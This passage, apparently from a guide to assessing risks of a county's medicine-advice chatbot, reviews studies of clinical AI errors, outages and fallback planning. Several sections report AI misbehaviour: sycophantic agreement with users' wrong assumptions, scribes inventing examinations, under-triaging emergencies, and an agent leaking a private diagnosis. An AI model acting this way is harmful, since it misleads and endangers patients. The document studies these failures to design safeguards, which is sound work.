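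Those models, GPT-4o among them, are now old. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from the car industry. Its dataset holds 3,000 cases, all about a car that accelerates or pulls when it shouldn't. Given three worked examples, every model scored at least 0.956 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.200 for tracing how the malfunction led to danger in the particular situation. Another model marked the answers, but its marks agreed closely with certified engineers' marks on a sample of 180 answers.

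For the county, a model could fill in the "person harmed" column fairly safely but would need close supervision on "cause". Wu and colleagues also found that the models rated risk poorly. The models wrongly put 14.9% of the hazards that need formal safety requirements into the class that needs none, and the share rose to 41.0% when they had to write out their reasoning first.

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025), Kaya, Bovell and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone on an STPA and on a functional resonance analysis (FRAM), a method that traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident. Neither chatbot considered the system as a whole or followed up on its own earlier answers. That is a serious weakness when doing an STPA, because each step uses the results of the one before. Tetteh and colleagues describe other typical errors,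 including safety standards that don't exist and requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

The strongest evidence for using a model comes from radiotherapy. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) studied a treatment-planning tool that experts had already analysed twice. Staff used four models to look for anything those analyses had missed. Of the 190 suggestions, they discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 new ones. The three that the experts rated most serious all concerned responsibility, for example when each person assumes that a colleague has checked the plan. Two groups of South African users agreed that such lapses could happen, though they had safeguards against them. The study had no comparison team that spent the same extra time without AI, so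 a third review might have found some of the 79 anyway.

The order of work may matter as much as the choice of model. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that people who start from an AI draft spend most of their effort checking what it contains and too little looking for what it leaves out. Siddique estimates, but did not measure, that checking takes 60% to 70% of their effort, and suggests that people make their own list first and then ask the model for gaps. This is roughly what happened in the radiotherapy study. Starting from a colleague's draft might have the same effect as starting from an AI draft. At the British cancer centre, one physicist drafted a list of 34 failures, and the rest of the team added only four and helped remove two.

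A model can also list hazards so quickly that sorting them becomes a problem. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards for under two dollars, and the researchers merged these into 50 with its help. Some of the 50, such as the lack of a monitoring dashboard, are missing safeguards rather than hazards. To illustrate the next step, the researchers picked three: weak personalisation, the missing dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They did not pick the hazard of the app sending people onto trails in dangerous conditions, which was also among the 50. The county should pull out every entry that could kill someone before it organises the rest.

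### When to stop

A team can always think of one more entry, and as Siddique points out, nobody can verify before launch that an analysis has found every failure. The county therefore needs a rule for when to stop adding entries that doesn't require the list to be complete.

Tetteh and colleagues' software creates four empty slots for every control action, one for each type of error. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. People can do the same on paper. If the county's diagram has 12 control actions, the team has 48 slots to fill and can easily spot any left blank.

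The county stops listing when it has met three conditions:

- Every slot holds an entry or a written reason for having none. The same goes for each group of people on the county's list, each of the five causes of harm, and each subdomain of the MIT catalogue.
- Someone has compared the register with incidents that the team didn't use to build it, such as calls to the old evening line and cases from the public databases. Every incident that could happen with this chatbot fits an existing row.
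- Two people who haven't seen the register, perhaps a home carer and a night nurse, have each spent an hour writing their own list. Neither has come up with anything that needs a new mitigation.

If a comparison turns up something new, the team adds it, looks for others like it, and repeats the check with different incidents or different people. Once a round finds nothing new, the team dates the register and examines the entries. It starts listing again if the county changes the model, adds a tool or opens the service to a new group.

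## Planning for faults in ordinary use

The county's register will have several kinds of fault, and a safeguard that catches an invented dose may do nothing about a missing warning.

### Invented facts, misread sources and old leaflets

The county's chatbot searches a store of leaflets before it replies, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. When the search finds no leaflet for a drug, the model can still write a confident paragraph about it. The usual remedy is to have the model answer only from approved documents.

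*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for retrieval. Its benchmark adapts 100 real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Twenty language models, including GPT-5.5, and four clinical tools that use retrieval then wrote advice on the cases, mostly in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the retrieval tools had the lowest rates. These rates are for advice followed exactly, so they don't predict injuries. Retrieval may not explain the whole difference, because the clinical tools probably also have instructions tailored to medical advice.

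A model can misreport a source even when it has the right one in full. AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient, often do this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Two AI reviewers had to reject every alleged error they reasonably could. Even so, 31.3% of the 565 notes had at least one confirmed failure, often in the details of allergies and medicines. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for consultations that took place by phone.

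*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) describes similar errors. The province had tested 20 scribes on two simulated recordings before approving them. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine added things nobody had said. Will Falk, a consultant cited by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests were several years old and that better systems have since appeared. He may be right about those products, but the scribes Fox and colleagues tested in the summer of 2026 still got medicines wrong.

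Published error rates vary too widely for a deployer to assume that one applies to its own system. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports rates of invented content in medical summaries from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count. The 1.47% is a share of sentences, so if errors fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the inventions behind the 1.47% figure could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Error rates also depend on the reviewers' instructions. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a sample of their notes, they found failures in 28% to 97% of them, depending on the standard they applied.

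Doctors make these mistakes as well. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, a news report on a study of 100 hospital stays, says that AI-written discharge summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies than doctors' summaries but were just as likely to include something unsupported.

*Large language models in healthcare*, a review, warns that retrieval can also fail when sources are incomplete, outdated or irrelevant. If the county's weekly copy fails after a publisher lowers a maximum dose, a checker that compares the reply with the stored leaflet will accept the old figure. The county can guard against this by giving every leaflet an expiry date, using software that won't use an expired one, and setting up an alert for failed copies. Expiry dates don't help when a publisher withdraws a leaflet early, so the weekly job also has to delete withdrawn leaflets.

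If the search returns nothing suitable, the chatbot should abstain by saying that it can't answer and naming someone who can. Wu and colleagues warn that models cannot reliably signal uncertainty, so the trigger should be something that ordinary software can check, such as the lack of a leaflet for the named drug. Abstaining can also cause harm. The NOHARM researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any model. The figure would presumably be lower for the county's questions, because a doctor had sought help with every NOHARM case, but a resident who gets no answer after 6 p.m. may guess.

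### Missing warnings

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM. The county's system could make this kind of error by giving the correct dose of ibuprofen without mentioning blood thinners. Every sentence in the reply would be true, so neither the daughter nor her father would have reason to doubt it. In the benchmark, advice often counted as missing if the system had implied it without stating it. That may be too strict for advice written for doctors, but a worried relative could easily miss an implied warning.

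Many developers add a second model to check the first one's work. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They removed, added or altered one fact in accurate clinical notes, then gave eight designs of AI checker the transcript and measured how well each could tell the damaged note from the intact one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. This is likely because a model checking for omissions has no text to examine.

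Results improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. If those rates held for the chatbot, the county would miss nearly two-thirds of the replies with omissions and hold up about 34 complete replies a day.

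Unlike a scribe's checker, the county knows in advance what many replies must contain. Its pharmacist can write a short list of required warnings for each common drug, and the software can add any that a reply omits. The list won't cover rare drugs, or warnings that matter only because of something the resident said earlier in the conversation.

Two other studies give some support for using several models. In NOHARM, a team of models did better than the best single model only if a strong model did the final review. Review by a different model also worked slightly better than self-review, by 2.6 points on the benchmark's score. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of advice on treating strokes, a group of models working together cut the average rate of invented content from 33.6% to 20.6% and omissions from 38.5% to 24.5%. These are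 real improvements, but the remaining rates would still be unacceptable in a pharmacy.

Asking the model to be thorough takes less work, but it can make its answers worse. In NOHARM, a prompt that encouraged complete answers improved the general models' performance but worsened that of the clinical tools. The county would have to test such a prompt on its own system.

### Wrong urgency

A reply can describe an illness accurately and still tell someone to wait when they should go to hospital. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. Each response had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from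 staying at home to going to the emergency department. Three doctors had already agreed on the right level. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

That figure comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma reply, the chatbot noted a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, then gave reasons to discount it. In an extra set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot never recommended less urgent care than was needed.

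The answer format also affects the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. On the emergency cases, the models advised too little urgency in 17% of responses in the original exam-style format. The rate rose to 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text, and fell to 21% when they had to answer the same messages with a single letter. In all the free-text errors, the models recommended getting care the same day. That could be too slow for a severe asthma attack, but it is much better than advice to wait two days.

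*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in July 2026. Respiratory physicians graded replies to 150 patients' questions without knowing which model had written each reply. The table shows results for the first round of replies, except in the last column, which compares two rounds.

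| Model | Too little urgency, 50 emergency questions | Major safety errors, all 150 questions | Clinically consistent when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% | 3.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 6.0% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 22% | 10.0% | 84.7% |

A third of the questions were deliberately about emergencies, probably a far larger share than the county would see. Developers have released newer models since July, so the county should treat these rates as a reason to run its own test rather than as a forecast.

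Xiao and colleagues conclude that such models should not decide on their own about emergencies, changes to medication or oxygen settings. The county can restrict the chatbot's scope accordingly. When a resident mentions chest pain, collapse or heavy bleeding, the software shows the emergency number and stops the model from judging how serious the problem is. But residents don't always use the expected words, and a rule that is triggered too easily would send too many people to the nurse line. ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to minor complaints.

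Automatic warnings can fail unexpectedly. ChatGPT Health has a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with the case of a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also included normal test results. Across 14 versions of such cases, the banner appeared for only four. The county should therefore keep the emergency and crisis numbers on the page even when the software detects no danger. Some people will stop noticing the numbers, so the chatbot should also repeat them in its reply when it detects a warning sign.

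Escalation to a person works only if someone answers, so an evening transfer has to go to a service that is open.

### Agreement with the user

Residents often word a question to suggest the answer they want, as in "He's had ibuprofen with his warfarin for years, so one more is fine, isn't it?" A model may say yes because models tend to go along with their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

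False details in a question can mislead a model. Respan (2026), a software vendor, describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, planted one invented detail, such as a fake lab test, in each of 300 medical cases. Six models accepted or elaborated on the detail 65.9% of the time, and a one-line warning in the prompt cut this to 44.2%. A follow-up reportedly found a rate of 65% for GPT-5, so a newer model did not solve the problem. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) suggests that experts can mislead models too. In that study, researchers gave models wrong next steps for a patient as if a clinician had proposed them, and clinicians judged that 246 of the 259 rated steps could cause harm.

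The effect was smaller in ChatGPT Health. When a relative offered reassurance, the advice changed in 13.3% of borderline cases, up from 3.3%, and nearly all the changed advice was still medically acceptable.

A routine update can make a model more agreeable without the deployer doing anything. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

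OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this stage of training, the developer scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. People sometimes give high ratings to replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

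Before launch, the update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. By Sunday, April 27, the sycophancy was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test results are good.

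OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A deployer can guard against such changes by using a dated version of the model that doesn't change without notice, and rerunning its safety tests before accepting a new one. Those tests should include each question twice, once worded neutrally and once worded to assume the wrong answer. The county's database check for dangerous pairs of drugs also helps, because its result doesn't depend on how the daughter phrases her question. It can't help with beliefs that no database covers, such as a resident's conviction that the pharmacy is poisoning her. The chatbot should neither endorse nor argue with a belief like that, and should offer her a person to talk to.

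### Safeguards in long conversations

A chatbot that responds well to a first message about suicide may respond badly to the fortieth. The model normally processes the conversation as it writes each reply, so the county's instructions make up a smaller share of the text as the resident's account grows. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. It has also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

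It is hard to say how much safeguards weaken during long conversations, because most tests of health advice stop after one reply. NOHARM used single questions, and Xiao and colleagues started a new conversation each time. A good score on either test is little evidence of how a system will respond after an hour of conversation.

The county can limit the length of a conversation and then start a new one, since few questions about medicines need 40 messages. A separate program can also check each new message for signs of danger without reading the earlier ones, so that they can't influence the result. Both measures lose context. A resident who has to start again may leave out the overdose she mentioned earlier, and the program can't tell from "it's worse now" alone what has become worse. The program should therefore keep a short record of any danger it has found and carry that record into the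 new conversation.

### Wrong actions through tools

AI systems that operate tools can harm people through their actions as well as through bad advice. An assistant that reorders prescriptions might place the same order twice or send it to an old address. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that harms a user even though every tool works and nobody has attacked the system. The assistant moves a meeting to make room for the user's medical appointment, then emails colleagues and reveals that the appointment is for a sexually transmitted disease.

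They propose enforcing rules in separate software that intercepts every action before it happens. The software always blocks some actions, requires some, allows some freely, and holds the rest until a person confirms them. The county could require the software to display the emergency number before every transfer to a nurse, whatever the model outputs. For an assistant that reorders medicines, a rule could block a second order within the same month.

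Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of their design and found that, within the limits of that analysis, the rules prevented every leak they had defined. They had not yet built the software for real systems, so there is no failure rate from actual use. The rules also depend on correct labels for data and tools, and they can't prevent a permitted action that is medically wrong. Even with a limit of one order a month, an order for the wrong drug is dangerous. Frequent requests for confirmation don't solve this, because people soon approve them without reading. The safest choice is often to leave a tool out, as the county did when it gave its chatbot no way to order anything.

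### A wrong maximum dose, from question to injury

A man types, "mum has the 650 arthritis acetaminophen, whats the most she can take in a day". Her tablets contain 650 mg each, and the limit on their leaflet is six in 24 hours, or 3,900 mg. The document store also holds the leaflet for ordinary 325 mg tablets, where the limit is ten, or 3,250 mg. The search ranks the ordinary leaflet first, so the model correctly copies the limit from that leaflet and replies that an adult can take up to ten tablets in 24 hours, with a link to the leaflet.

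Ten of his mother's tablets contain 6,500 mg, above the usual adult limit of 4,000 mg a day. She is small and has been eating little. Her back hurts, so she takes ten a day over a long weekend. On Sunday she feels sick and blames her lunch, and her liver is failing by the time she sees a doctor.

The county goes through its possible safeguards and records what each would have done.

| Safeguard | Effect in this case | How it can fail |
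|---|---|---|
| Answering only from approved leaflets | None, because the figure came from one | The search picks the wrong product |
| A second model that compares the reply with the leaflet | None, because they match | It can catch the error only if it also compares the leaflet with the question |
| Abstaining until the product and strength are certain | The chatbot asks him to read the name and strength from the box | He misreads the box, or his mother has thrown it away |
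| Calculation by ordinary software | The program multiplies ten by 650 mg and blocks the reply | The model passes it the wrong strength, or she also takes a cold remedy that contains acetaminophen |
| Escalation to a person | A pharmacist or nurse asks what else she takes | The nurse line is closed |

The reasons for having ordinary software do the calculation come more from engineering than from trials. A program that looks up a limit and multiplies two numbers gives the same result every time, and the county can test it on every product in its table. The model still has to pass the right product to the program, so the county has the resident choose the product from a list instead of letting the model infer it from the message. For any question about a maximum dose, the page also asks about other medicines that contain the same ingredient. If the resident isn't sure, the page gives no dose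 and shows the phone number of a 24-hour poison control line.

The register entry reads: "The search returns the leaflet for a different strength (cause), so the chatbot gives a maximum of ten tablets instead of six (hazard), and a resident's mother who takes them for several days (person harmed) suffers liver failure (harm)."

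## Planning for outages and withdrawn service

A program that catches wrong doses doesn't help a resident who gets no reply, so the county needs separate register entries for outages. It needs more than one because a service can become unavailable in several ways, and staff notice some sooner than others.

### Four ways to lose a service

In a total loss, the page doesn't load or shows an error, so the resident can at least tell that she needs to ask someone else. A total loss can happen while the model itself is working. OpenAI describes a night when an incompatible configuration update stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, which disrupted logins and conversations in ChatGPT.

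A slow response gives her no such signal. On June 2, 2026, from about 9:46 p.m. until just after midnight Pacific time, some requests to OpenAI's models took longer than normal to start producing a response, according to OpenAI (2026). The county's nurse line is closed at that hour. Someone watching a typing indicator has reason to expect an answer and may wait for it instead of phoning. A monitor that counts only error messages can also miss the problem, since a slow request may eventually succeed.

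A service can also keep replying promptly while its answers get worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that caused this in its model Claude in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 version at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers. The county classifies a wrong reply from such a bug as a fault, but it still needs an outage plan because staff may have to take the chatbot down.

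Users' impressions are a weak test for this kind of decline. In early 2026 some developers accused Anthropic of quietly downgrading a later model, Opus 4.6, but Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes only perceived declines. The county can do better by asking its chatbot the same 50 questions every morning. If a bug affects 16% of requests, about eight of the 50 would be affected and a decline would probably show, but if it affects only 0.8%, two mornings out of three would include no affected request.

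Finally, a service can end for good. A deployer that uses a dated version of a model avoids unannounced changes, but the supplier will eventually retire that version. Governments can also end a service. In 2026 President Trump directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, in a post quoted in Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. An agency that followed the order literally had no time to test a replacement. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, treats the government's power to shut a supplier down as a risk for investors, but it is also a risk for patients who rely on the supplier's model.

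### How a missing service hurts people

Often a task simply stops. The daughter can't find out whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, so her father guesses.

In other cases staff can't take the task back. The county no longer has anyone on the phones in the evening, and the nurses it still employs may be out of practice. The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths on the screen. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The tool was not generative AI, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations, such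 as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients.

By contrast, customer-support agents who had used a generative assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, according to research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that Wu cites in *AIDA* (2026). Perhaps the agents learned from the wording the assistant suggested, whereas doctors search less carefully when a tool highlights growths for them. It's unclear which pattern nurses would follow, so the county can hedge by having them answer some interaction questions each month without the chatbot.

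People who use a chatbot for company can suffer when it disappears, even if a more capable one replaces it the same day. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because many users objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some of the writers had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others were attached to it as a companion. *Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) surveyed users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, and found reactions ranging from indifference to deep grief. Both studies drew on people who chose to speak up, so they can't show how common such grief is or how often it becomes serious psychological harm.

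Researchers have hardly measured injuries from AI outages. Wu, for example, studied how outages affect people who write cryptocurrency trading software. The closest substitute is research on an outage that did not involve generative AI. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found that internet-connected services were disrupted that day at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, about a third. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patients. The researchers counted services rather than injured patients, so the county cannot take an injury rate from their study.

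### How often services fail

Wu's registry, the AI Incident and Disruption Archive (AIDA), is the broadest count of outages. It covers 30 providers of models, cloud computing and programming tools since January 2025, and lists 5,868 incidents, excluding duplicates. Of these, 709 were disruptions of one to 24 hours that affected developers using models from 17 companies. They lasted 3.6 hours on average.

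Anthropic had 303 of those disruptions, totalling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. Each company therefore had some disruption about 5% of the time over nearly 22 months. Many deployers would have noticed far less, because an entry may concern only one product or a higher error rate. But the totals exclude disruptions shorter than an hour, and ten minutes without advice can be too long for someone with a severe allergic reaction.

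Wu found that 95% of providers' status reports give no root cause. Of the causes that companies did state for developer disruptions, 27% were failures at a cloud service they depended on, 20% were new releases or configuration changes, 19% overload, 15% software bugs and 14% network routing. These shares may be misleading, because companies might be more willing to name a cause when the failure was someone else's.

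An outage on July 23, 2026 shows how trouble at a cloud service spreads. According to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure provider was doing routine network maintenance when its maintenance system extended the work to extra devices and removed routes that carried traffic. Requests between OpenAI's services began to fail at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic to other regions about an hour later, and the provider undid its change by late morning. The provider's automatic defence against attacks that flood a network with junk traffic then prolonged the outage by switching on in more regions and dropping traffic there, which caused a second wave of errors. Everything was working again at about 2:26 p.m., nearly seven hours after the start.

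*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft researchers, describes incidents from the supplier's side between June 2020 and February 2024. Among severe incidents, 49.8% showed up as degraded performance, 35.7% as failed deployments and 14.5% as invalid output. People rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of all the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents at other cloud services. This may be partly because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. One monitor in the study raises an alarm only when more than 4% of calls fail over 60 minutes, so a smaller or briefer problem would not trigger it.

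Chen and colleagues also found that software bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers fixed only 7.6% by changing code. They often used a quicker fix, such as going back to the previous version. The county should keep the last working version of its own chatbot software so it can do the same.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 40% of those were timeouts. Monitors detected about 74% of the incidents. About 96% affected a single endpoint (an address to which customers send requests), so a spare endpoint at the same supplier would have helped in most cases. However, none of the 156 were in Microsoft's two most critical grades, where an outage across many endpoints would presumably appear.

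Ranganathan and colleagues list low traffic as one reason for late detection. The chatbot averages 23 conversations an hour, so the county can't rely on residents' failed requests to reveal an outage quickly. The county's own software should send the chatbot a test question every minute and check the answer and the response time.

### Three services down on one morning

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed for some users. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below are Pacific and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap*.

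| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:25 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | Shortly after 10 a.m. | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 a.m. | Fix at 8:17 a.m., declared resolved at 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

Nobody has established that the three outages shared a cause, and Xinhua notes that public information doesn't confirm one.

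A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible, because SpaceX rents its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). After the Memphis outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners". But Anthropic described its own problem only as an infrastructure issue, which could cover many kinds of fault.

ChatGPT's routing error looks separate from the Claude and Grok failures. It began more than an hour after them, so people who had given up on those services could have added to ChatGPT's load, but OpenAI didn't mention a rush of users in its explanation. A backup supplier could still fail if thousands of other customers switch to it in the same hour, so a county can ask for reserved capacity in its contract.

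The overlap could also plausibly be a coincidence. If three services each had some disruption 5% of the time, roughly the rate in Wu's registry for Anthropic and OpenAI, all three would be disrupted at once for about an hour a year by chance alone. If each were down only 0.5% of the time, that would fall to about four seconds. So the overlap is weak evidence of a shared cause unless outages are much rarer than they appear in the registry.

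According to Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini that morning, though Google never reported an outage. Some of those users may have blamed the wrong service, a weakness of any outage count based on complaints.

### What a second supplier buys

Availability is the share of time that a service works. A supplier with 99.5% availability is down for 0.5% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 44 hours. At the county's volume, about 1,000 conversations would fall in those hours, and ten of them would concern a dangerous pair of drugs. The nurse line is closed for 14 hours a day, so if outages come at random times, residents would have neither the chatbot nor a nurse for about 26 of the 44 hours.

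Suppose the county adds a second supplier with the same availability, and the two fail independently. Both are then down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 = 0.22 hours a year, or 13 minutes.

That result assumes the two suppliers fail independently. If 10% of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a failure at a cloud provider they both use, that cause alone takes both down for 4.4 hours a year. The other 90% still overlaps by chance for about 11 minutes. Both suppliers are then down together for about 4.6 hours a year, roughly 20 times as long as if they failed independently.

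Switching also takes time. If outages last 3.6 hours on average, as in Wu's registry, 44 hours of downtime a year means about 12 outages. If the county needs ten minutes to notice each one and switch, it loses about two more hours a year.

| Arrangement | Hours a year without a working model | Conversations affected, out of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 44 | 1,000 |
| Two independent suppliers, instant switch | 0.2 | 5 |
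| Two suppliers, 10% of downtime shared, instant switch | 4.6 | about 105 |
| Two suppliers, 10% shared, ten minutes to switch | 6.4 | about 145 |

The 99.5% and 10% figures are assumptions that the county would have to replace with its own. But the table suggests spending money on reducing shared downtime, because halving it would save more than two hours a year, while preventing every chance overlap would save 11 minutes. The county should therefore ask both suppliers which cloud companies, regions and rented data centres they use. It should also check its own systems, because one firm built all of its chat software and a second model won't help if that firm's servers fail.

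Sometimes a second host for the same model is enough. Anthropic's bug misrouted up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but never more than 0.18% of those sent through Amazon's cloud. But a different host can behave differently. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared companies that host the same openly available models and found differences in speed, in how much text the service accepts and in how it reports errors. Some hosts can return the wrong status code or an empty error message. If the county's software waits for a proper error before it switches, such a failure might never trigger the switch. The county has to run its full set of safety questions on the backup and test that the software switches to it correctly.

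### Designing the fallback

The cheapest fallback is a static page of ordinary text, which needs no model. In Wu's trading study, fewer people released new trading programs when AI services went down, but the programs already running kept trading because they didn't call a model. Whatever the county prepares in advance can keep working for the same reason.

The page lists the numbers for emergency services, the 24-hour poison control line and the suicide crisis line, and the nurse line's hours. It also includes a few warnings the pharmacist approved, including one about blood thinners and ibuprofen. The county keeps the page on a different web host from the chatbot and publishes it in each language its residents commonly use. People can't ask the page questions, so it can't replace the chatbot for someone who takes ten medicines.

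That person needs to talk to a human. If all 23 residents in an average hour phoned instead, at six minutes each, they would need 138 minutes of a nurse's time, so the county would need three nurses on duty, even without allowing for busy evenings. Few counties would pay for that every night in case of an outage. A more realistic plan has one nurse on call for urgent questions and an agreement with a neighbouring county's phone line, while routine questions wait until morning. This plan would still fall short of California's rule that an agency must provide the same level of service if its AI breaks down. The county should record that shortfall as residual risk and not claim that the static page satisfies the rule.

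A weaker model can keep the service running during part of an outage. On September 3, most Claude models had recovered by 8:49 a.m., while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still down, according to Schoon. A deployer that had already tested one of the recovered models could have restored service sooner, though it would still have been down for part of the outage. A small model on the county's own computers would not depend on the supplier, but would probably make more mistakes. The county can limit it to finding the right leaflet and showing the relevant passage word for word. If this limited version still fails the safety questions, residents are better off with the static page.

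Providers should give notice before they withdraw a model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, it gave users about two weeks. The county needs more time to test a new model, have the pharmacist review the answers and correct the problems, so its contract asks for six months' notice, with both models available for the last three. No contract can guarantee notice of a government order or a bankruptcy, which is another reason to keep a tested backup. The operator of a companion app should also tell users the closing date early, let them save their conversations, and give them a way to reach a person if they are struggling.

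Staff also have to practise, so the county holds a drill before launch and then twice a year, including once after 6 p.m. Someone cuts the connection to the model without warning the people on duty. An observer records how long they take to notice, whether the static page appears, and whether the on-call nurse answers. OpenAI likewise planned more exercises for the loss of a region after its July outage. The drill should include the return to normal, because some connections can still need attention after a supplier declares an incident over. After the September outage, OpenAI warned that some people who control Codex, its coding tool, remotely might have to pair their phones again. The county therefore runs its test questions before it reopens the chatbot.

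### A frozen screen at ten at night

A woman takes her first dose of an antibiotic, and her lips begin to swell. Her husband asks a chatbot, "wife just took amoxicillin and her lips have gone huge, normal?" The supplier's servers are overloaded, but the page shows three moving dots, as though a reply were coming. After two minutes he reloads it and asks again. By the time he gives up and calls 911, she is struggling to breathe.

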